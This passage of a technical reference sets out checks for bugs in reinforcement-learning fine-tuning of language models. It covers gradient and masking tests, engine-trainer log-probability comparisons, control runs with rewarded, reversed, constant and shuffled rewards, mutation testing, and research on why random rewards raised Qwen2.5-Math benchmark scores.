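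If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy gradient should be zero when the KL penalty and other extra loss terms are turned off. This test can expose a missing baseline if the batch is uneven. Suppose a batch from the three-token policy contains the first token twice and the second once, all with a reward of 1. Code without a baseline would give a gradient of 0.333, 0 and −0.333.

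Rewards of 0.1 are worth testing as well as rewards of 1. In Python's floating-point arithmetic, the mean of three rewards of 0.1 is slightly above 0.1. The deviations from the mean are only about $10^{-17}$ in size, but the standard deviation is equally small, so dividing one by the other gives all three answers an advantage of −1 instead of 0. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation prevents this.

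When the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities, every ratio should be 1 before the first optimizer step. If the ratios are clearly different from 1, the trainer's two passes differ. One of them might use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, apply a different temperature, or process the answers in a different order. On the second update with the same batch, the ratios should move away from 1. If they don't, the code is probably overwriting the old values each time, and the clip never takes effect. This test can't detect a fault in the engine, since both log-probabilities come from the trainer. It is also uninformative if the code copies the current log-probability as the old one, because the ratio is then 1 by construction.

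At each position the mask includes, the loss uses the log-probability of a target token id. A developer can test the mask by changing the target at a position that shouldn't count, while keeping the input text the same so that the context of later tokens doesn't change. The loss and gradient should stay the same. Changing the target for a token that the model wrote, including the one that ends its answer, should change the gradient.

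Comparing only the loss can miss a masking error. If the trainer recomputes the old values with the changed target, all ratios are still 1 and the loss is still minus the average advantage, so changing a token that the mask wrongly includes leaves the loss unchanged. Comparing the gradients reveals the error as long as the token's advantage isn't zero.

In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to validate training software, and report a mask error of this kind. One framework's mask for the model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so training didn't teach the model to stop. Their check compares every training example with a version built from the model's official chat template and tokenizer. They found 12 problems with tokens or masks, 11 of them silent, and this comparison caught most of them before any training run.

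Finally, splitting a batch differently should leave the gradient unchanged. To check this, a developer runs a batch of answers with very different lengths in one piece on one GPU, then in smaller pieces across several GPUs, and compares the gradients. This exposes averaging errors and lost micro-batches, and can also expose errors in how GPUs divide the model. Wen and colleagues found that one group of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times its proper gradient when eight GPUs shared each layer, because the software added up the GPUs' contributions twice. The bugs that *TTrace* reproduced in Megatron-LM include two that scaled the loss incorrectly, one when GPUs divided up the batch and one when they divided up long texts.

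### How close is close enough?

Two correct gradients from different splits still differ by rounding, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Wen and colleagues compute the relative error

$$s=\frac{\|g-g_{\mathrm{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\mathrm{ref}}\|}$$

where $g$ is the gradient under test and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from an independent implementation in FP32 on an ordinary processor. They then measure two kinds of noise: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between the reference in BF16 and in FP32. The check fails if $s$ exceeds four times the larger one.

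They apply this rule to each component of the model separately. Suppose one component's gradient is 1% as long as the full gradient. If a bug makes it eight times too large, the full gradient's length grows by only 0.3%, which nobody would notice on a chart, but the component's relative error is 7.

In the tests, runs without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise level, and the mildest defect that failed the check reached 4.35 times. The limit of 4 is close to both values, so a milder defect could pass.

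*TTrace* sets its limits by running a trusted single-GPU program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much rounding affects each part of the model. For the two bugs the paper plots, the errors were about 100 times a BF16 rounding error, far above the normal differences.

A failed check doesn't measure how much damage the error would do. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a constant factor of eight would mostly cancel out, but a reversed sign would remain.

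### Scoring the same tokens in both programs

Before the first update, the team samples a few dozen answers from the inference engine using the real run's settings. It then passes the exact token ids to the trainer and, for each token, subtracts the engine's log-probability from the trainer's.

The comparison is most useful while each program still holds the weights it loaded itself. Wen and colleagues found that one framework swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 experts when it loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so size checks didn't catch the error. Supervised training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed the tests for stable training. In an RL system, an engine that had loaded the model correctly would have differed from such a trainer on most tokens.

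The average difference should be tiny when both programs use BF16, but a few large values don't prove a bug, since rounding alone produced differences near 1.0 on single tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. The location of the large values is more informative, because a cluster after tool calls or message boundaries suggests wrong tokens. The check is worth repeating after each engine speedup. If outputs change, Verma recommends first measuring the KL divergence from a BF16 engine's answers and looking for changed expert choices.

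When loading checkpoints, Wen and colleagues first fill every parameter with NaN, so that any parameter the software skips is obvious. A team could do the same to the engine's weights before copying weights to it. Otherwise, a copy that does nothing would pass a check made before the first update, because the old and new weights are still the same.

This comparison doesn't involve the reward, so an update with the wrong sign would pass it.

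### Did the rewarded tokens become likelier?

The update-direction test covers the whole path from the reward to the engine's new probabilities:

1. Let the engine score a batch of stored answers with the old weights.
2. Take one optimizer step on that batch and copy the weights to the engine.
3. Let the engine score the same token ids again.
4. Subtract the old log-probabilities from the new ones and compare the signs with the rewards.

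After the update, tokens in answers with above-average reward should mostly become more likely, and tokens in answers with below-average reward less likely. This comparison should use the checker's raw reward, because if the code reversed the reward before computing advantages, the update would still appear correct when compared with those advantages.

If the log-probabilities hardly move, the copy may have failed or the weights may not have changed. Wen and colleagues examined a run that stored its weights only in BF16 and used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Of the sampled weights that the step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding usually erases a step that small. The *Beyond Precision* runs used an even smaller learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so a trainer needs to keep a higher-precision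 copy of the weights. Rounding may also make an engine with 8-bit weights respond only erratically to a single step.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* got its 17.3% figure for Qwen3-1.7B from a version of this test. After each update, the paper rescored past answers to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and counted the tokens whose probability had moved against the sign of their advantage. The 17.3% came from the ordinary engine, presumably vLLM as in the paper's other experiments. With the matched engine VeXact, the count was zero.

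The 17.3% is hard to interpret, because even a perfect update can move some tokens against their own advantage. All tokens share the same weights. With a plain gradient step and learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\eta\sum_i w_iA_i\,\nabla\log p_i\cdot\nabla\log p_j$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of token $i$ and $w_i$ its weight in the average. The term for $i=j$ always has the sign of the token's own advantage. The terms for other tokens can have either sign, and together they can be larger.

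Suppose the correct answer in the four-rollout example and one wrong answer both begin with "First", while the other two wrong answers begin with "Let". The advantages for "First" are +1.73 and −0.58, which add up to +1.15, so a correct update makes the word more likely. Its probability therefore also rises in the wrong answer, where its advantage is negative, and one of the four opening tokens moves against its advantage.

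This makes VeXact's count of zero surprising. The paper's GRPO runs sampled eight answers per problem, and answers to the same problem often start with the same words. If one answer is right and another wrong, an update can't make their shared opening tokens both more and less likely. Perhaps the test left out these tokens or used a batch without them, but the paper's short description doesn't explain the count.

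Measurement noise could account for part of the 17.3%, since an ordinary engine's probabilities vary with the batch. If this noise followed a bell curve and every token's true change were as large as the noise's standard deviation, about 16% of the tokens would appear to move the wrong way. VeXact removes both the noise and the mismatch, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It is also unclear from the description which program scored the answers after the update. If the ordinary engine scored them before the update and the trainer scored them after, every difference would include the mismatch.

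The share of misaligned tokens therefore has no natural passing threshold, so a team needs a reference to compare it with. A matched engine is the strictest reference, but few teams have one. The trainer is an easier reference to use, because it can also score the tokens before and after the step. Shared weights affect both programs alike, so a token that rises in the trainer and falls in the engine points to mismatch, noise or a faulty copy. Scoring the batch twice in the engine, with no update in between, shows how much of this disagreement is noise.

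An average over all tokens gives a clearer test than a count. Let $g=\sum_i w_iA_i\nabla\log p_i$ be the policy gradient for the batch. Multiplying each token's change by $w_jA_j$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_j w_jA_j\,\Delta\log p_j\approx\eta\,\|g\|^2$$

The right side can't be negative, however the tokens influence each other. In the three-token example with a learning rate of 0.1, it is 0.0074. A reversed sign makes the sum negative, and a failed copy leaves it near zero. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the learning rate, so the expected value becomes $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g$. The formula holds only for a small step with the KL penalty, gradient clipping and weight decay switched off.

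The sum would still look normal if the mask included a tool's output, because the update moves those tokens in the direction of their advantage too. The test also covers a single step, so it can't detect a bias that does harm only after hundreds of updates.

### Does each check fail when it should?

When the code is correct, a check that can never fail gives the same result as one that works. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Wen and colleagues add that fault to a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. Developers of an RL system can do the same with errors they have reason to worry about. The table lists five such errors and the checks that should catch them.

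| Planted fault | Three-token case | Unchanged-result tests | Engine against trainer, before the step | Update direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minus sign in front of the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mask includes tool output | No | Yes | No | No |
| Only the first micro-batch counts | No | Yes | No | Perhaps, as too small a change |
| Engine reports probabilities from before temperature scaling | No | No | Yes | No |
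| Engine never loads new weights | No | No | No | Yes |

### What automatic checkers have found

Writing such tests for every part of a large system takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules by monitoring example programs known to work. Such rules might be that an optimizer step must change the weights, or that copies of the same weight on different GPUs must stay equal. TrainCheck also infers when each rule applies, since GPUs hold copies of some layers but separate pieces of others.

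The rule about equal copies would have caught an error in the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. DeepSpeed clipped certain gradients on the first GPU only, so copies that should have stayed identical drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days. In a small reproduction, the error first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third. TrainCheck had learned the rule from a run on two GPUs.

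Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 silent errors they had reproduced, only six of which came from the study that guided its design. TrainCheck detected 18 within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed one error that ended training too early because of a wrong step count and another that corrupted a saved checkpoint. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs, including one in Hugging Face's Accelerate library. In that bug, if a program created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs, the optimizer updated weights that the model no longer used.

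TrainCheck stores a short fingerprint of each set of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The fingerprints show whether weights changed or copies differ, but not whether a change had the right sign, so a reversed reward would probably break none of TrainCheck's rules.

*TTrace* compares the numbers that two programs compute. It found one Megatron-LM bug in 54 seconds, whereas the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. To locate a fault, it feeds each component the same input in both programs, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next. But it will miss a wrong sign in a loss function that both programs share, because their numbers will still match.

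Wen and colleagues avoid some shared errors by taking their references from each model's official release. In September and October 2026, they found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. They first detected 29 of the silent problems by comparing single parts of the training process with a reference, and only one by watching whole runs. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed as stable.

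These numbers are good evidence for testing parts before running the whole, but they come from supervised training. The check on the optimizer step defines the correct loss as the average cross-entropy, the standard loss for copying example answers. It doesn't cover advantages, importance ratios, clipping or the KL penalty, so a team using such a tool for RL still has to write tests for those itself.

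## What can a short run with a known reward prove?

A system can pass every test of a single update and still fail once it repeats the update, copies the weights and samples again. A control run covers this whole loop by training for a few dozen steps with the real engine, trainer and settings, but with a reward whose effect is easy to predict and count.

### Four runs with predictions

The reward should depend on something a program can check in the finished text, such as whether an answer contains a certain word. The model should already produce this feature fairly often, because GRPO learns only from groups in which some answers have it and others don't. With eight answers per group, 94% of groups are mixed when the feature initially appears in 30% of answers, but only 8% are mixed when it appears in 1%.

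In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for every answer that contained the string "python". The share of answers with Python code rose from 65% to over 99% within 20 steps. Several other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote no code at the start. If the rewarded feature never appears, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing, even if the training code has no bugs.

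A full control consists of four runs from the same starting weights:

1. **Rewarded:** Answers with the feature earn 1 and others 0. The feature should become more common.
2. **Reversed:** The same rewards are multiplied by −1. The feature should become rarer.
3. **Constant:** Every answer earns the same reward. Nothing should change except through the KL penalty.
4. **Shuffled:** The software computes the rewards as in the first run, then shuffles them within each group. The feature should show no trend.

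In the constant run, every answer gets the same reward, so all GRPO advantages are zero. If the policy also starts equal to the reference model, the KL gradient is zero too, and with weight decay off the weights should not change. Shao and colleagues confirmed that training with a reward of 0 for every answer had no effect.

A second run with a constant reward can test the KL penalty. It starts from a checkpoint of the rewarded run and uses the original model as the reference, so the penalty should pull the feature back towards its original frequency. A penalty with the wrong sign would push the frequency further away, and a k1 penalty in the loss would have no effect on average. A checkpoint where the feature's frequency is about 90% works better than one at 99%, because the correct KL gradient becomes small again when one option is almost certain.

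The team should write down the expected direction, size and timing of each change before it starts, because this makes a disappointing curve harder to explain away afterwards. It might predict that a feature starting at 30% will exceed 80% within 30 steps in the rewarded run, fall below 10% in the reversed run, and stay within 5 points of 30% in the shuffled run. The team should count the feature in the engine's text, since a bug could also have reversed the logged reward.

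The shuffled run will drift a little by chance. In a model with a single adjustable score and a feature that appears in 50% of rollouts, the total push in the rewarded run is √N times the typical random push in the shuffled run, where N is the total number of rollouts. For 20 steps of 512 rollouts, that factor is about 100. Real models can drift in many more ways, so a few shuffled runs with different random seeds help measure the normal range.

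### What the results imply

| Rewarded | Reversed | Constant | Shuffled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Still | No trend | The reward reaches the weights with the right sign |
| Down | Up | Still | No trend | A reversed sign |
| Up | Up | Still | No trend | Negative advantages lose their minus sign |
| Up | Still | Still | No trend | The code raises negative rewards to 0 |
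| Up | Up | Still | Up | Something other than the reward favours the feature |
| No trend | No trend | Still | No trend | Rewards reach the wrong answers |
| Still | Still | Still | Still | An empty mask or a failed weight copy |

The third row shows why the reversed run is necessary. Suppose the feature starts at 30%, so answers with it have an advantage of +1.53 and the others −0.65. A bug that drops the minus sign turns −0.65 into +0.65. The update then reinforces every answer, but those with the feature more strongly, so the feature rises towards 50% and the rewarded run seems to work. In the reversed run, the correct advantages are −1.53 and +0.65, but the bug again produces +1.53 and +0.65, so the feature rises when it should fall.

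A sign reversal can also go unnoticed in a single run. Suppose the feature would rise by 30 points without any useful reward, and the reward should add 10 points but the bug makes it subtract 10. The rewarded run still gains 20 points, and the error shows only when the reversed run gains 40. A background trend this large is realistic, since the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 95.6% in one of Shao and colleagues' runs with random rewards.

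### Problems the model can already solve

A word-count reward can show whether training moves in the right direction, but not whether it gets as far as it should. To test how far training gets, Qi and colleagues built a set of math problems they call a sanity test. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to generate 40 answers to each problem in MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

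The model has therefore solved every problem in the set at least eight times, and none of them is trivial. Even if the model solves a problem only 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones. A sound training method should be able to reach almost 100% accuracy on these problems. Qi and colleagues suggest a pass mark such as 95%.

In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, another training library, then collapsed. Truncating the token ratios raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. Of the mismatch corrections added to GRPO, only weighting or rejecting whole answers kept training stable, and that reached 95% at best. With FP16, training reached 99%.

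On ordinary data, a curve that climbs to 73% could look like a success, because nobody knows how many of the problems the model could learn to solve. For the sanity set, that number is known, so the set can expose errors that only slow or stop learning.

A failed run doesn't show what caused the failure. The same GRPO method peaked 11 points lower in verl than in Oat, and Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the libraries spread work across GPUs. They had also found and fixed a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO before these experiments. A team that suspects a coding error should start with a combination of method, precision and software that has passed the test, then change one part at a time.

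The set also needs rebuilding for each starting model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* used the same problems to train Qwen3-1.7B. Even with its matched engine, the reward stayed around 0.93, which would narrowly fail a 95% test. This doesn't indicate a bug, because the filter had selected problems that a different model could solve. A pass shows that the system can fit its training problems, but Qi and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

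### Why random rewards raised math scores

The shuffled run should teach the model nothing, yet Shao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
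| It matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts some answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from them or got worse.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, a token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel on average while its probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Below 0.8, the clip removes only the downward push, and above 1.2, only the upward one.

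*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping favours likely tokens. A token with an old probability of 50% can reach both clip limits, 40% and 60%, so the clip holds it between them. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so the average push is upward. The same applies to any token with an old probability above 83%.

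The clip could therefore strengthen habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If both rates had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 95.6%, accuracy would have risen by about 10 points. That is roughly half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have contributed.

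Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by switching off the clip in the code and, separately, by making only one update per batch, so that every ratio stayed at 1. Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain within 650 steps. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. This is good evidence that the clip contributes, but runs this noisy could hide a smaller effect from another source.

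A shuffled control run should therefore make one update per batch, which removes this bias. A second shuffled run with the real number of updates shows how much the clip adds. The word "python" would be a poor feature for this test in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had memorized the benchmark. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model, the rate was 0% for both.

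Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave unstable gains at best, which faded on the longer problems. A reversed reward quickly ruined the model's accuracy. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment changed the kind of task and the reward, which gave partial credit for close answers, as well as the model's familiarity with the problems. Memorization is also compatible with the clip explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clip strengthens memorized answers because the model already assigns them high probability.

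Other replies complicate both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that gains depend on how strong the model already is. The work behind that explanation found that the clip's bias was too small to provide a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how varied its output is. Its experiments used training data that was not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

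*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt also contained the instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. So the prompt can influence what random updates reinforce, even if it contains no real problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

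### What a rising benchmark score proves

A higher score shows that the new weights do better on those questions with that prompt and that grading method. It doesn't show that the update followed the reward, since rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. It also doesn't show that the reward favoured right answers, since rewards based on wrong labels produced more than four fifths of that gain.

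A higher score also doesn't prove that the model learned new mathematics. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official or standardized results. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with good prompting, which requires no training.

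A run with shuffled rewards and the same settings otherwise is a better baseline than the untrained model. In Shao and colleagues' table, correct rewards gained 7.7 points more than random ones, and only this difference is evidence that the reward's content mattered. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points with 500 questions, not counting variation between training runs. New questions and a second model family make the comparison more convincing. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

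### Testing the tests

A team can also use planted faults, like the five in the previous section, to measure how good a whole set of checks is. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and count how many of these mutants the tests detect, or "kill".

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to RL programs for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They examined 2,787 posts and other records of problems on GitHub and Stack Exchange and derived 15 kinds of mutation from the real faults they found. They implemented eight, including changing how often a network updates and cutting training short.

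RL results vary with the random seed, so a single bad run doesn't prove that a test has detected a fault. Thomas and colleagues trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones ("mutants") with matching seeds. They counted a test as detecting the fault if success rates differed significantly in at least half of the pairs, not counting pairs in which the normal agent did worse. They discarded faults with no detectable effect and trivial ones that made the agent fail in over 90% of the situations it had previously handled.

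On the spacecraft task with PPO, easy test situations killed 8% of the mutants on average, while situations selected to provoke failures killed 73%. A control task for a language model can also be too easy. If the feature reaches 99% within a few steps, a system that learns at half the proper speed may still pass, so the team should also record how long a trusted version takes.

μPRL doesn't plant a reversed sign or a wrong loss, because it assumes that developers use a reliable RL library. An earlier tool, RLMutation, includes mistakes in the algorithm itself, such as a wrong loss function. In Thomas and colleagues' comparison, even the easy tests killed between 83% and 100% of its mutants. Blatant faults may thus be easy to catch in small tasks, but these experiments didn't involve language models.

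For RL fine-tuning, the errors in this reference can serve as the faults to plant, and many need only a one-line change. Each fault must affect the run in the chosen configuration. TRL's wrong KL ratio, for example, has no effect if $\beta$ is zero, so a check that misses it there isn't necessarily weak. The team should also run the checks several times on the unmodified program, because a check that always fails would appear to detect every planted fault.

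Even if the checks catch 10 out of 10 planted faults, the true detection rate for faults of that kind could be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With 20 out of 20, the limit is 86%. These figures assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that occur in practice, but a list of known bugs isn't a random sample.

### What short runs miss

Some faults take longer to appear than a control run lasts. In the experiments described earlier, a mixture-of-experts model improved for 280 steps before it declined, and a smaller model's final collapse came after step 1,600. Qi and colleagues saw BF16 training become unstable after about 150 steps in a 3-billion-parameter model, and after about 600 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with adapters. A 30-step control run judged only by its reward would have passed in all these cases. The mismatch may give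 an earlier warning, since Qi and colleagues found that it grew before every collapse and stayed bounded in stable runs.

Short answers hide errors that build up with length. The theoretical upper bound on the bias from mismatched engines grows with the square of the answer's length, so it is more than 6,000 times lower for 100 tokens than for 8,000. Short tasks also rarely trigger timeouts, length limits or rewritten conversation histories.

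A small dense model can't reveal whether the two programs route tokens to different experts, because it has none, and a run on one GPU can't reveal errors in how GPUs share work. For example, the gradient error that Wen and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared when eight GPUs shared each layer. At least one control run should therefore use the full model on all the devices of the real run. Repeating it from a late checkpoint could expose problems that depend on changes in the weights during training, though it wouldn't test the hundreds of updates in between.

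### Which check should catch which error?

In the table, "shown" means the check, or a close equivalent, exposed such an error in an experiment or a real program. "Inferred" means the check should catch the error, given how the error works. Teams can test the inferred entries by introducing the error on purpose and running the check.

| Error | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward or loss | Three-token case, rewarded and reversed control runs | Inferred |
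| Reversed KL penalty | Constant reward, starting from a policy that has moved | Inferred |
| KL estimate with the wrong gradient | Small example with a known optimum | Shown in Tang and Munos's simulation |
| One ratio for the whole answer in the KL correction | Comparison with the published formula | Shown in TRL |
| Wrong averaging over micro-batches | Same data in a second program | Shown in supervised training |
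| Lost micro-batches | Same batch, split differently | Inferred |
| Mask that omits the model's own tokens | Comparison with the official chat template | Shown in supervised training |
| Mask that includes a tool's output | Changed target at a position that shouldn't count | Inferred |
| Probabilities from before temperature scaling or filters | Sampling with top-k set to 1 | Inferred |
| Different tokens for the same text | Decoding and re-encoding | Shown on answers from four models |
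| Template that rewrites earlier turns | Comparison of a short and a longer conversation | Shown for Qwen3 |
| Batch that leaves out certain answers | Comparison of all rollouts with those used for training | Shown for answers that hit the length limit |
| Mismatch between engine and trainer | Sanity set, comparison with a matched engine | Shown by Qi and colleagues and with VeXact |
| Failed weight copy | Update-direction test, rewarded control run | Inferred |
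| Samples that are too old | Effective sample size | Shown for one model, but the threshold is uncertain |
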